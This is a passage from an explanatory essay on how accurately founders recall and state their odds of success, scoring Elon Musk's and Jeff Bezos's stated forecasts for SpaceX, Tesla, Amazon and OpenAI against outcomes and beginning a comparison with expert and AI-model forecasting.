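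The two interviews were 33 months apart on average, and always at least 11. Founders with longer gaps were no more biased, perhaps because the bias had fully set in by the time of the earliest second interviews. Age and experience of starting a business made no clear difference either.

Only education made a difference. Cassar and Craig's equation predicts a fall in recalled odds of about 16 points for a typical founder who had not been to college, 24 points for one who had, and almost none for one with postgraduate education. Only about 30 founders were in that last group, and the equation explained less than 8% of the variation, so postgraduate education is weak grounds for trusting a founder's memory.

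Cassar and Craig were most interested in how this affects learning. A founder who said 77% and then failed has a Brier score of 0.59. If the founder remembers saying 59%, the score appears to be 0.35, so the mistake looks smaller than it was and the founder has less reason to be cautious next time. Of the founders who had quit, 86% thought another start-up of theirs would have a better chance than the last one, and only 1.5% thought it would have a worse one. About 39% said they would "most certainly" be involved in another.

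Expecting better odds isn't necessarily a mistake. Among the venture-backed founders that Gompers and colleagues studied, those with an earlier failure did slightly better than first-time founders. The panel didn't record how much better its founders expected to do, so we can't tell whether they expected too much.

### Other readings of the fall

The first interview asked how likely the business was to be operating in five years, whoever owned it. The later one asked for the probability that it would "become an operating business". A business can't be operating in five years without first becoming an operating business, so a consistent founder should have given a higher probability in the later interview. The fall is therefore more striking if founders noticed the difference in wording.

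The later question has a more serious problem. It asked founders what the probability *was* when they got involved, not what they had *thought* it was. A founder who had since learned that the market was hopeless could truthfully give a low figure without misremembering anything. The founders also gave the chance they would now assign to a similar start-up, which averaged 61.3%, close to the 58.8% they recalled for their own. The spreads that Cassar and Craig report imply a correlation of about 0.29 between those two answers, roughly twice the correlation between the recalled odds and the original ones. Some founders probably answered the recall question with their current opinion.

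The lower figure might also be an accurate memory of an earlier, more cautious view, if founders had become more hopeful between getting involved and their first interview. The panel first interviewed people who were already working on their business, but later asked them to recall their odds at the moment they got involved. The survey by Cooper and colleagues gives this explanation little support, since owners who had just started were as hopeful as the rest. Cassar and Craig argue that the delay before the first interview makes hindsight bias harder to detect, but that is true only if founders had become less hopeful by then.

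Forgetting could also account for part of the fall. At least a quarter of the founders recalled exactly 50%, which is what many people say when they have no idea. For forgetting to explain the whole fall, about two-thirds of the founders would have had to forget and answer 50% while the rest remembered perfectly, and that seems too many.

The panel asked only the people who quit to recall their odds, so there is no comparison with founders who succeeded. If successful founders had originally said 77%, we would expect them to recall more than that if they have hindsight bias, and something closer to 50% if they have forgotten. Cassar and Craig point out that successful founders may instead recall odds that are too low, because the harder the task was, the more credit they deserve.

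### What Musk has said since 2015

No one has surveyed a large group of successful founders to see how they recall odds they had earlier put on record. There are only individual cases, and Musk's is the best documented because he has repeated his figure so often.

| Date and occasion | Company | What he recalled | The event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, interview with Steve Jurvetson | Both | "Maybe 10%" | Success |
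| March 2018, South by Southwest festival | Both | Less than 10% | Success |
| September 2020, tweet | Both | More than 90% | Both companies worth $0 |
| April 2022, opening of Tesla's Texas factory | Tesla | 10%, "optimistically" | Success |
| June 2023, VivaTech conference in Paris | Tesla | No figure; he thought it would fail | Failure |
| June 2026, SpaceX's stock market listing | SpaceX | Less than 10% | "Succeeding at all" |

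The 2015 remark comes from Stanford eCorner's transcript *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015). Jurvetson was not a sceptical interviewer, since his firm had invested in both companies. EVANNEX, which sells Tesla accessories, includes the 2020 tweet in its blog post *Against all odds, Elon Musk was able to achieve success* and the 2022 speech in *How Elon Musk predicted failure for Tesla and proved himself wrong*. EM360Tech covered the Paris conference.

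The figures look alike, but the tweet describes a different event. Suppose that there was exactly a 90% chance that both companies would end up worthless, and that each had the same chance p of being worth something. If their fates were independent, then

(1 − p)² = 0.9, so p = 5.1%

If one shared cause, such as Musk's own money, decided the fate of both companies, each had a 10% chance of success. If the money could save only one of them, each had a 5% chance. He said "more than" 90%, so all of these figures are upper limits. If the companies were independent, the 2015 figure of 10% for each would imply only an 81% chance that both became worthless.

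A company can also be worth more than $0 without having succeeded, for example if it sells its factory and patents for a few million dollars. If half of the outcomes above $0 were like that, the tweet would imply that each company had about a 2.5% chance of success.

Musk may not have meant any of this, since a tweet is not a careful forecast. He may have meant that each company separately had a 90% chance of failing. An estimate of around 5% for each company would fit all the figures except the first. But readers can't tell whether he is recalling 10%, 5% or a general feeling that he would probably lose his money.

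Reporters sometimes add to the confusion by treating survival and success as the same thing. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the 2026 remark about "succeeding at all" and ends the same article by saying that Musk gave the company less than a 10% chance of surviving. A rocket company can survive for decades on small contracts, so its odds of survival could be several times its odds of success.

### Looking for an earlier record

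The 2015 interview is the earliest easily traced source for the 10% figure, though an older one may exist. Musk gave the interview 13 years after he founded SpaceX and seven years after both companies nearly went bankrupt, so the figure is still a recalled estimate.

Musk's earlier statements about the companies include both warnings and promises. In October 2003, he told a Stanford audience that space was a hard business for first-time founders because it needed so much capital (Stanford eCorner, *Space Travel is Not for the First-Time Entrepreneur*, 2003). He said people kept telling him the joke that the fastest way to make a small fortune in aerospace is to start with a large one.

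In a 2007 television interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the presenter asked Elon Musk about his remark that SpaceX was committed to "failing in a new way". Musk replied that it was committed to succeeding, but he hoped others would learn from its mistakes if it failed. He also said that SpaceX had no serious competition. In 2008, a Wired reporter asked how he stayed optimistic when SpaceX's rockets kept failing. He dismissed both optimism and pessimism and said he was "hell-bent on making it work", as quoted in *Elon Musk warns ‘If you need encouragement to start a company’* (Mollman, 2023).

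None of this contradicts a private estimate of 10%, because someone can be determined to do a thing they think will probably fail. It doesn't support that number either. The odds Musk gave at the time were for single flights and were much higher, such as 85% to 90% for Falcon 1's third launch.

### Why a winner might recall low odds

Hindsight bias should have raised the odds Musk remembers, so if it has affected his memory, his original odds were even lower than the ones he reports. Otherwise, either he remembers correctly or something else has lowered the figure.

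Musk's memory of his early odds is plausibly accurate. The record of earlier launch companies supports odds of roughly 5% to 15% that SpaceX would become a lasting business, and the record of car makers supports 2% to 10% for Tesla. Musk also had plenty of warning. One friend made him watch videos of exploding rockets. Tom Mueller, his first hire at SpaceX, asked him to put two years' salary in escrow in case the company failed, and Musk agreed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The agreement is good evidence that people around him took failure seriously in 2002, because nobody made it with a later audience in mind.

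Musk has also said he thought the odds were so low that he didn't want to risk anyone's money but his own at the start. His behaviour doesn't show whether he thought so at the time, because a founder might pay for everything either to protect friends from an expected loss or to keep the shares of an expected success. Other people did risk some money at Tesla, where he put in about $6.3 million of the $7.5 million raised in 2004.

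Founders who want credit for their success would recall lower odds, as Cassar and Craig suggested. Musk's 2020 tweet fits this well, because he followed his estimate by saying that it took "an utterly insane amount of work" to move the odds above roughly zero. Low odds also make a better story, especially for employees on the morning of a stock market listing or for 15,000 fans at a factory opening. By then, admitting that the company had once been a long shot would no longer deter investors.

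Modesty is harder to separate from this, because someone who says "I thought it would fail" admits to a poor forecast but also claims a greater achievement. If modesty were the main reason, we would expect the founder to credit luck or other people. Musk thanked the Tesla team in 2022, but in his tweet he credited hard work.

Real surprise at the outcome could also lower the odds he recalls. He said in 2019 that he had never really thought Tesla would be that successful. When an outcome still seems astonishing, sense-making can reverse hindsight bias. His low figure would then be sincere but still unreliable.

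If one of the founders who quit recalled odds of 10%, the best guess from Cassar and Craig's figures is that the founder had originally said about 70%. That can't be applied directly to Musk, because his companies succeeded and he was attempting something much harder than most of the 198 were. But telling the same story for 11 years doesn't make it more reliable, because each time he may be remembering the last time he told it. Musk probably did think in the early 2000s that failure was more likely than success, but there is much less reason to trust the figure of 10%, which is also a common way of saying "a long shot".

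### Bezos and the 70% warning

Jeff Bezos says he stated his odds to investors before the outcome was known. In an interview in Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, he recalls telling his parents that there was a 70% chance they would lose the few hundred thousand dollars they were putting into Amazon. He thought he was giving himself "triple the normal odds", since only about 10% of start-ups succeed at all.

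Bezos started from a base rate, as Kahneman recommended, but his adjustment was large. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds of success by 3.9, while in the study by Gompers and colleagues, a founder's earlier success multiplied them by only about 1.95. An earlier success would therefore raise 10% to about 18%, and Bezos had never founded a company before.

He now seems to agree that he was too generous. In late 2024 he told an audience in New York that he used to give everyone he asked for money the same 70% warning, and that this might have been "a little naive" (Smith, 2026, *‘I had to take 60 meetings’*). He thought the warning was true, but that if anything he had overstated his chances.

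Bezos separates what he believed then from what he now thinks the chance really was, which the panel's question combined. He still recalls the figure as 70% and has revised only his view of how accurate it was. Hindsight bias would normally make Amazon's success look more likely in retrospect, but he now thinks it was less likely than he believed at the time. He also attributes much of the success to luck, which fits modesty better than a wish for credit.

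The 70% is still a recalled estimate, because the evidence for it is Bezos's own account of what he said. It is easier to trust than Musk's 10% because about 60 potential investors heard Bezos make his case in 1995, and any of them could contradict him. The estimate also refers to a clear event, losing the whole investment, although Bezos sometimes treats avoiding a total loss as success.

The warning was also against his interest. He was raising $1 million at a valuation of $5 million. Even without compensation for the years of waiting, an investor who believed the company had a 30% chance of success needed it to be worth nearly $17 million if it succeeded to break even on average, compared with about $8 million at a 60% chance. Two-thirds of the people he met turned him down.

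Bezos says the low odds also helped him, because a founder who accepts from the beginning that the company will probably fail has less self-doubt and can spend the early money removing the biggest risks one at a time.

Not every successful founder recalls having been cautious. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gave no odds, but he said in 2023 that building the company had been "a million times harder" than he expected, and that nobody who knew what was coming would start a company. Three famous founders can't show what is typical of successful ones, particularly because interviewers mostly ask about early expectations when a founder's company has become enormous.

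### Redefining success afterwards

A founder who remembers the odds accurately can still change how the forecast scores by redefining success. Falcon 1's second flight, in March 2007, reached space but not orbit because its engine shut down about 90 seconds too early. SpaceX's first launch had also failed to reach orbit. In May 2008, SpaceNews reported Musk's argument that the record should be one success and one failure, or at least carry an asterisk. He said several new customers had signed up since the second flight, so it was a success in their eyes, "which is really where it counts".

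Musk chose his standard for success after seeing the result. He had a case, since the rocket carried no satellite and a test can be worth its cost even if it misses its target. If a forecaster had given the flight a 60% chance of success, the squared gap between forecast and outcome would be 0.36 if the flight counts as a failure and 0.16 if it counts as a success. For the third flight, which was to carry a satellite for the Pentagon, Musk accepted a stricter standard, saying that the passing grade for a launch was 100%.

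Musk also revised his account of when he would give up. Before the first flight in 2006, he had said he would be inclined to stop if three launches failed. By May 2008, after two failures, he called that a stupid comment and said reporters had quoted only part of it. He explained that he had meant SpaceX would stop if its customers abandoned it. The third launch failed that summer, and the fourth reached orbit. Following the rule as reported would have ended the company just before its first success, so changing it was a good decision. But anyone who had used the rule to forecast when SpaceX would close would have been wrong.

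Some founders define several versions of success in advance, which makes it easier to choose among them later. In the 2007 interview, Musk said that one of the most valuable things Tesla could do was show the big car makers that electric cars worked and that people would buy them. By that standard, Tesla could have succeeded even if it had gone bankrupt.

In December 2023, Musk offered another standard, saying that in over 100 financing rounds he had "never lost money for an investor even once", as Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says it ‘establishes I’m not delusional’ about valuations*. He added that he couldn't stop people from selling when they shouldn't, which makes the claim very hard to refute while the companies are still operating. By this standard, investors who sold at a loss don't count, because they shouldn't have sold, and those who still hold their shares can always wait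 for the price to recover. To check the claim, one would have to fix the date on which an investor bought and the date by which they should be able to sell at a gain.

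## Testing Elon Musk's stated odds against the record

Nobody can score the 10% odds of success Musk gave SpaceX and Tesla, because the earliest known record of them dates from after both companies had succeeded. But since 2008 he has often given reporters odds for a single flight or landing shortly before it happened. The outcomes are fairly clear, so anyone can check these odds against them.

### Six forecasts about orbital flights

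The table uses the midpoint when Musk gave a range.

| Date | Event | Musk's odds | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Falcon 1's third flight succeeds | 85–90% | No | 0.77 |
| June 2010 | Falcon 9's first flight succeeds | About 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| December 2010 | Falcon 9's second flight succeeds | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| December 2010 | The Dragon capsule on that flight does everything it should | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
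| March 2023 | Starship's first full flight reaches orbit | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| March 2023 | Starship reaches orbit during 2023 | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The two figures from December 2010 come from an interview in Clark (2010), *Setting the odds*. That flight was the first trip to orbit for Dragon, SpaceX's cargo capsule. Musk gave both forecasts for Starship, the company's largest rocket, at an investor conference, according to Wall (2023), *SpaceX's Starship has 50% chance of success on 1st orbital flight*.

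Starship flew only twice in 2023. It broke up about four minutes into the first flight, in April, and in November the upper stage exploded shortly before its engines were due to shut down. Both flights were planned to end slightly short of a full orbit, and neither got that far.

The squared gaps add up to 1.89, which gives a Brier score of 0.31. Musk would have done better by saying 50% every time, for a score of 0.25.

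His score of 0.31 is weak evidence that he is a poor forecaster. Someone whose odds were exactly right would score about 0.17 on average on these six questions, but would score 0.31 or worse by chance about 7% of the time if the results were independent.

The score also depends heavily on one flight. Falcon 1's third launch failed because the first stage hit the second after they separated. SpaceX fixed the problem by waiting a few seconds longer before separating them, and the next flight reached orbit less than two months later. If the third flight had used the longer delay and succeeded, Musk's score would have been 0.19.

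The two Starship forecasts overlap as well. Success on the first flight would have made both come true and lowered the score to 0.21.

Musk sometimes knew the base rate and departed from it. He told Clark that second launches of new rockets "don't have a great track record", but still gave Falcon 9's second flight a 90% chance because the first had gone well and SpaceX had fixed a few minor faults. The second flight succeeded. For Falcon 1's third flight, newcomers' record suggested a chance of about 67%, but Musk gave higher odds and the flight failed. A 67% forecast would have had a squared gap of 0.44, compared with 0.77 for Musk's.

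### Eight more forecasts

News reports contain at least eight more forecasts clear enough to score. Most concern SpaceX's attempts to land its rocket boosters for reuse.

| Date | Event | Musk's odds | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | A booster lands and can fly again, within 12 months | 80–90% | No | 0.72 |
| January 2015 | The first landing on a platform at sea succeeds | 50% | No | 0.25 |
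| April 2015 | The next attempt at sea succeeds | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| April 2015 | A booster lands by the end of the year | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| February 2018 | Falcon Heavy's first flight succeeds | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| December 2020 | The Starship prototype SN8 lands in one piece | 33% | No | 0.11 |
| June 2023 | Starship's second flight reaches orbit | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| April 2024 | SpaceX catches a Starship booster by the end of the year | 80–90% | Yes | 0.02 |

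These eight have an average squared gap of 0.25, and all 14 have a Brier score of 0.28. The average chance Musk gave was 67%, but only six of the 14 events (43%) happened. If his odds had been right and the events independent, six or fewer would have happened about 4% of the time. The events were related, so the true figure is likely to be higher, but he was probably somewhat too optimistic.

Musk did better on first flights than one might expect. He gave Falcon 9, Dragon, Falcon Heavy and Starship an average 59% chance of success, and three of the four succeeded.

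Musk's forecasts were worst just after a failure, when an engineer who has fixed one fault can easily forget about those nobody has found yet. Falcon 1's third flight, the April 2015 landing and Starship's second flight all followed a failure that SpaceX thought it had fixed, and each failed for a new reason. Before Starship's second flight, Musk said SpaceX had made more than 1,000 changes and the result would depend on stage separation, according to The Columbian. The stages separated as planned, but the upper stage failed later.

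At least once, Musk gave lower odds than a colleague at SpaceX. Before the April 2015 landing attempt, Hans Koenigsmann, the executive in charge of mission assurance, put the chance of success at 75%, "maybe 80", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can SpaceX land a rocket stage on a floating barge this time?* Musk said 50%. The booster came down too hard and did not survive.

Some of Musk's 50% figures may have meant only that he didn't know. When asked what had gone into his estimate for the January 2015 landing, he answered, "I pretty much made that up. I have no idea" (SpaceNews). The booster reached the platform, but the fins that steered it ran out of hydraulic fluid (Davis, 2015, *Watch the Incredible 'Rapid Unscheduled Disassembly' of SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket*). A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the landing succeeds or fails.

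### How the choice of quotations changes the score

Reporters ask Musk for odds before risky flights but rarely before routine satellite launches, so his published forecasts are mostly about unusually hard questions, on which even a very good forecaster would score badly. SpaceX has flown Falcon 9 hundreds of times with very few failures. If he had given each of those flights a 98% chance of success, his score over them would have been below 0.01.

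Musk's overall score depends heavily on whether a prediction about several events counts as one forecast or many. In January 2016, he tweeted that about 70% of that year's remaining booster landings would succeed, and "hopefully" 90% in 2017 (Defense Daily, 2016). Five of the next seven attempts in 2016 succeeded, or 71%, as did all 14 in 2017. Counting each landing as a separate forecast would add 21 forecasts with an average squared gap of 0.07, lowering his overall score from 0.28 to 0.16.

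Omitting forecasts has a similar effect. An admirer who omitted the two worst of the 14 forecasts would get a score of 0.20, and a critic who omitted the two best would get 0.32, even if both quoted Musk accurately.

He sometimes gave more than one number. Before Falcon Heavy's first flight, he said it felt like a two-thirds chance but was really 50-50, according to *Elon Musk Couldn’t Contain His Excitement About the Falcon Heavy Launch* (Zipkin, 2018). The flight succeeded, so the first figure has a squared gap of 0.11 and the second 0.25. Correcting for his own optimism made his score worse in this case.

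Musk also had a reason to sound pessimistic before a high-profile first flight, because low expectations make a failure less embarrassing. In 2017 he said he would count it as a win if Falcon Heavy got far enough from the launch pad not to damage it. If he was lowering expectations on purpose, his private odds for first flights were higher than the ones in the table. Since three of the four flights succeeded, those private odds might have scored better.

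Other forecasts are hard to score because it isn't clear whether they came true. Musk's 80% forecast of a landing by the end of 2015 came true if any landing counts. Engadget's *SpaceX rocket launched successfully, landed 'too hard for survival'* (2015) describes it as the chance of "a successful landing", and a SpaceX booster landed that December (Murray, 2015, *Elon Musk Makes A Landing*). But the booster landed on the ground in Florida. If Musk meant a landing on the platform at sea, where SpaceX was trying to land in April, he was wrong, and the score for all 14 forecasts rises to 0.32.

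In 2021 Musk gave the Starship prototype SN10 a 60% chance of landing in one piece. It landed upright and blew up about eight minutes later (Reuters' *SpaceX Starship rocket prototype nails landing... then blows up*). The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.16 if that counts as landing in one piece and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the table omits SN10.

It also leaves out Musk's 2018 statement that there was a 70% chance he would move to Mars, reported in *Elon Musk Says There’s a 70% Chance He’ll Move to Mars* (Price, 2018). That forecast has no deadline, so nobody can count it as wrong while he is alive.

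### Odds that contradict each other

A set of odds is coherent if the numbers could all be right at once. Checking this doesn't require waiting for an outcome. For example, a whole mission can't be more likely to succeed than any of its parts.

Musk broke this rule in the December 2010 interview. He gave the rocket a 90% chance and the capsule a 60% chance. For the whole mission, which needed both, he gave three figures: 60%, "maybe" 70%, and finally "2-in-3". Only the first is possible, and only if his 60% for the capsule already included the risk of a rocket failure. If he meant the capsule's chance once the rocket had worked, the mission's chance was 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

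Someone willing to bet at such odds would be certain to lose money. Suppose Musk thinks a ticket that pays $100 if the whole mission succeeds is worth $67, and one that pays $100 if the capsule succeeds is worth $60. A rival who sells him the first ticket and buys the second from him is $7 ahead. If the whole mission succeeds, the two $100 payouts cancel and the rival keeps the $7. If it fails, the rival owes nothing and keeps at least the $7.

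It would be unfair to read too much into a few figures given aloud in one interview, but they let a later writer choose odds between 54% and 70% for the same mission. Because the mission succeeded, the squared difference between forecast and outcome could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.21.

The two Starship forecasts from March 2023 were coherent. If the first flight had a 50% chance and the year as a whole had 80%, then later flights in 2023 had a 60% chance of reaching orbit if the first one failed:

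1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

After the first flight failed, Musk put the odds for the second at "like 60%". That was consistent with his earlier figures if SpaceX flew only once more that year, as it did.

In October 2014, The Space Review quoted Musk as saying that there would be at least a dozen launches in the next 12 months, and that one of them would probably land a booster that could fly again. If 12 landing attempts were independent, each would need only a 15% chance of success to give about an 86% chance of at least one success.

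The mistake was about the number of attempts. SpaceX launched six times in those 12 months and tried to land on the platform only twice. The sea was too rough in February, and in June a rocket broke up on the way to orbit, which stopped launches for months. Two attempts with a 15% chance each would have given only a 28% chance of at least one landing. The first landing came two months after the deadline, and SpaceX didn't reuse a booster until 2017.

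### Schedules

Musk's missed launch dates are better known than his odds. A date without a probability has no Brier score, but one can compare the wait he expected with the actual wait. When he named a period, the table counts to the end of it.

| Date | What Musk expected | When it happened | Actual wait ÷ expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Falcon 1 ready by the end of 2003 | First flew in March 2006 | 4.5 |
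| 2011 | Falcon Heavy flies in 2013 or 2014 | February 2018 | About 2 |
| July 2017 | Falcon Heavy flies in November 2017 | February 2018 | 1.5 |
| February 2022 | Starship's first full flight in a month or two | April 2023 | 7 |
| April 2024 | Starship's fourth flight in about a month | June 2024 | 2 |

In the 2003 interview with SpaceNews, Musk also expected two or three launches by the end of 2004, but there were none. Morris (2017) described the Falcon Heavy delays as part of "a tradition of Muskian optimism". The regulator was partly responsible for the Starship delay. Musk expected government approval in March 2022 and warned that a demand for more information could delay it by over half a year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX's Starship rocket could make its first orbital flight* (2022).

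If each date had been his median estimate, with the event as likely to come before it as after, about half should have come early. All five came late, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time. The list is probably biased towards delays, since reporters are more likely to bring up an old forecast when it was wrong. SpaceNews reported that in an April 2024 presentation, he said SpaceX might try to catch a Starship booster as soon as the fifth flight, but admitted that this schedule was "success-oriented". SpaceX caught one on that flight in October, according to *Musk declares ‘science fiction without the fiction’ after giant SpaceX booster lands* (Dunn, 2024).

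Doubling every wait in the table, a crude form of reference class forecasting, would have been roughly right three times out of five. The two bad misses were both first flights of a completely new rocket that Musk had thought was nearly ready.

Mars is the longest-running example. In 2016 Musk suggested a landing by 2018, and he later moved the date to 2022, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* (2026). In May 2025 he gave a 50-50 chance of launching an uncrewed Starship to Mars in late 2026, when Earth and Mars would next be well placed for the trip (SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Still Hoping for First Starship to Mars Next Year* (2025)). He said this depended on learning to refuel Starship in orbit. Within months he called 2028 more likely, according to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Sours On Starship 2026 Mars Launch* (2025), and in 2026 SpaceX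 decided to build a city on the Moon first.

If we score the original 50% when the year ends, the squared gap will be 0.25 either way. If we score his later, lower odds, he will do better. Forecasting tournaments usually average scores over every day the question was open, so changing one's mind early helps much more than changing it at the last minute. Scoring Musk this way would require knowing when he changed his mind, which he doesn't regularly announce.

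### A forecast that depended on nothing changing

Musk's most extreme odds were for OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018. That December he emailed OpenAI's leaders to say that its chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI (2024) published the email during a lawsuit Musk had brought against it.

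In the email, Musk gave the 0% for OpenAI "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and added that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI is now one of Google's main competitors. If the condition is ignored, the squared gap between his forecast and the outcome is 1, the worst possible.

In March 2019, less than three months after the email, OpenAI announced a new company that could take money from investors, whose returns it capped. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and many billions followed. Because the condition for Musk's forecast was no longer true, the forecast can't be scored.

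To get an overall chance from a conditional forecast, one needs two more numbers:

chance of success = chance of change × chance if things change + chance of no change × chance if nothing changes

Musk gave only the last of these chances, 0%. If he thought OpenAI had a 20% chance of changing dramatically, and a 30% chance of success if it did, his overall odds were 6%. If he thought both chances were 80%, his overall odds were 64%. The email is consistent with either estimate.

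The condition also makes the forecast hard to refute. If OpenAI had failed, that would have confirmed it, and since OpenAI succeeded, Musk can say the change must have been dramatic enough. He could have avoided this by defining the change in advance, for example as raising $1 billion by the end of 2020.

Two of his other forecasts about OpenAI have the same problem. In January 2018 he wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" unless it took immediate and dramatic action. In early February he endorsed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He thought this would still leave only a small chance of matching Google, but said "It just isn't zero". OpenAI never joined Tesla, so nobody can score that forecast either.

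People who repeat the forecast can easily leave out its condition. In an earlier statement, from March of that year, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk left after "saying that our probability of success was 0". The statement mentions no condition. OpenAI was defending itself against his lawsuit and had a reason to make him look like a bad judge of its prospects.

Musk may also have exaggerated Google's lead on purpose. In a 2016 email, also among those OpenAI published, he told colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible strategic advice, but odds chosen that way are not meant to be calibrated.

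### What two successes say about 10%

Musk has said that SpaceX and Tesla each had about a 10% chance of success, and both succeeded. We can work out how much that should raise our estimate by multiplying the old odds by a likelihood ratio, as with a founder's earlier record.

Suppose we want to compare a true chance of 10% with a true chance of 50%. One success is five times as likely if the chance was 50%. If the two companies' fates were independent, two successes are 25 times as likely:

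(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 25

After the two successes, someone who had thought 10% nine times as plausible as 50% should favour 50% by 25 to 9, which gives it a 74% probability, but someone who had thought 10% a thousand times as plausible should still believe 10%. Successes alone always favour the highest figure considered, so they favour 100% over 10% by 100 to 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how plausible each figure seemed beforehand, which is why the base rates of car and rocket companies matter.

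The outcomes of SpaceX and Tesla were not independent. According to Fortune (2026), Musk made about $200 million from selling his first two companies, Zip2 and PayPal, and used it to start SpaceX and invest in Tesla. The companies also shared his reputation, and success at one made it easier to raise money for the other.

If two companies each have a chance p, and r is the correlation between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

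p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both succeed if each has a 10% chance | Both succeed if each has a 50% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 30% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 37.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Even a mild correlation removes more than half of the evidence. Two unlikely ventures both succeeding is very surprising if they are independent, but much less so if the same piece of luck could have helped both. With a correlation of 1, the second success adds no evidence.

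A shared cause can also make double success less likely than it would be if the outcomes were independent. In 2008 both companies were nearly out of money, and every dollar Musk put into one was unavailable to the other. If that was the main link between them, the correlation was negative, and at −0.05 the ratio rises to 43. But the companies needed the same money for only a short time, while his reputation helped both for many years, so the overall correlation was probably positive.

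It also matters whether the shared cause is luck or skill. If Musk is an unusually good founder, that would have helped both companies, but it would also be a reason to think the true odds were high all along. Low interest rates or a rising stock market would have helped both without being evidence of his ability.

### Picking the winner first

People ask about Musk's odds because he succeeded, but the calculation so far treats him as if someone had chosen him in 2002 and then watched what happened. This selection effect can remove nearly all the evidence about how risky such ventures are.

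Suppose many founders each start two ventures, all the outcomes are independent, and we hear only about founders who succeed twice. The table shows the probability that at least one founder succeeds twice.

| Number of founders | If every venture has a 10% chance | If every venture has a 50% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| 10 | 10% | 94% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |
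| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 100% | 1 |

If 10,000 founders each started two ventures, each with an independent 10% chance of success, we would expect about 100 of them to succeed twice. The most famous of these might well give interviews about having beaten the odds. We therefore can't tell from the existence of such a person whether the odds for everyone were 10% or 50%.

Founders are not all alike, and the one who succeeded twice is more likely to be exceptional, though less so than the ratio of 25 suggests. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 founders are exceptional and have a 50% chance of success in each venture, while the other 9,900 have a 10% chance.

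- **Exceptional founders:** 100 × 0.25 = 25 succeed twice.
- **Ordinary founders:** 9,900 × 0.01 = 99 succeed twice.

Of the 124 founders who succeed twice, only 25, or 20%, are exceptional. The two successes, with their ratio of 25, raise the probability that a founder is exceptional only to 20% because exceptional founders are just 1% of the whole group. Most people who think about Musk start from a much higher figure than 1% because they already know how things turned out. A third venture by a founder who succeeded twice would have about an 18% chance of success.

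The case is even weaker if the same causes affect both of a founder's ventures. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes, about 38 exceptional founders and 545 ordinary ones would succeed twice, so the probability that a founder with two successes is exceptional falls to 6%.

These examples are simplified, since far fewer than 10,000 people have tried to start both a rocket company and a car company. The relevant group is everyone who might have become as famous as Musk by succeeding at two very difficult things. Nobody knows how large that group is or how many of its members were exceptional.

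The evidence is stronger against very low odds. If each of the 10,000 founders had a one-in-a-thousand chance with each venture, the chance that at least one of them would succeed twice would be about 1%. With a 1% chance for each venture, it rises to 63%. Musk's two successes are therefore a good reason to doubt that the odds were one in a thousand, but they fit odds of 1%, 10% and 50% about equally well if he was picked from a group that large.

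## Whether investors, experts and AI models forecast better

Fourteen forecasts suggest that Musk is somewhat too optimistic, but they are too few to show much more. Experts have a longer record, having rated hundreds of inventions and start-ups before their outcomes were known. Researchers have recently given the same task to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both have plenty of room to improve on founders' own forecasts, since the survival odds that Finnish and American founders gave barely distinguished the ventures that lasted from those that closed.

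### Experts who rated inventions

The Inventor's Assistance Program at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, reviewed more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the programme's ratings with what happened to the ideas.

An analyst, usually an engineer, read the inventor's documents, looked up similar ideas in a library of past reviews and rated the new one on 37 points, such as development risk and likely profitability. The analyst then gave the idea an overall grade from A to E, using judgment rather than a formula, and colleagues discussed the grade before agreeing on it. Each review took five to seven hours. Years later, researchers telephoned the inventors and asked whether they had started to sell the invention.

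| Grade | Advice | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | Collect more data first | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful, do not develop further | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

In the first period, ideas with higher grades were more likely to reach the market. Åstebro and Koehler treat A, B and C as forecasts of success and D and E as forecasts of failure. By that measure, the analysts were right 79% of the time. But someone who forecast failure for every idea would have been right 89% of the time, because only 60 of the 559 ideas reached the market.

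Two other measures are more useful when success is rare. Precision is the share of a forecaster's picks that succeed, and recall is the share of all successes that the forecaster picked. The analysts picked 148 ideas, of which 45 succeeded, so their precision was 30%, nearly three times the base rate of 11%. Their recall was 75%.

In the second period, precision fell to 18%, against a base rate of 9%, and recall fell to 35%. The analysts picked only 76 ideas, of which about 14 succeeded. Åstebro and Koehler nevertheless conclude that the analysts went on forecasting well. Accuracy did rise, to 81%, but it rose because the analysts forecast failure more often and most ideas fail.

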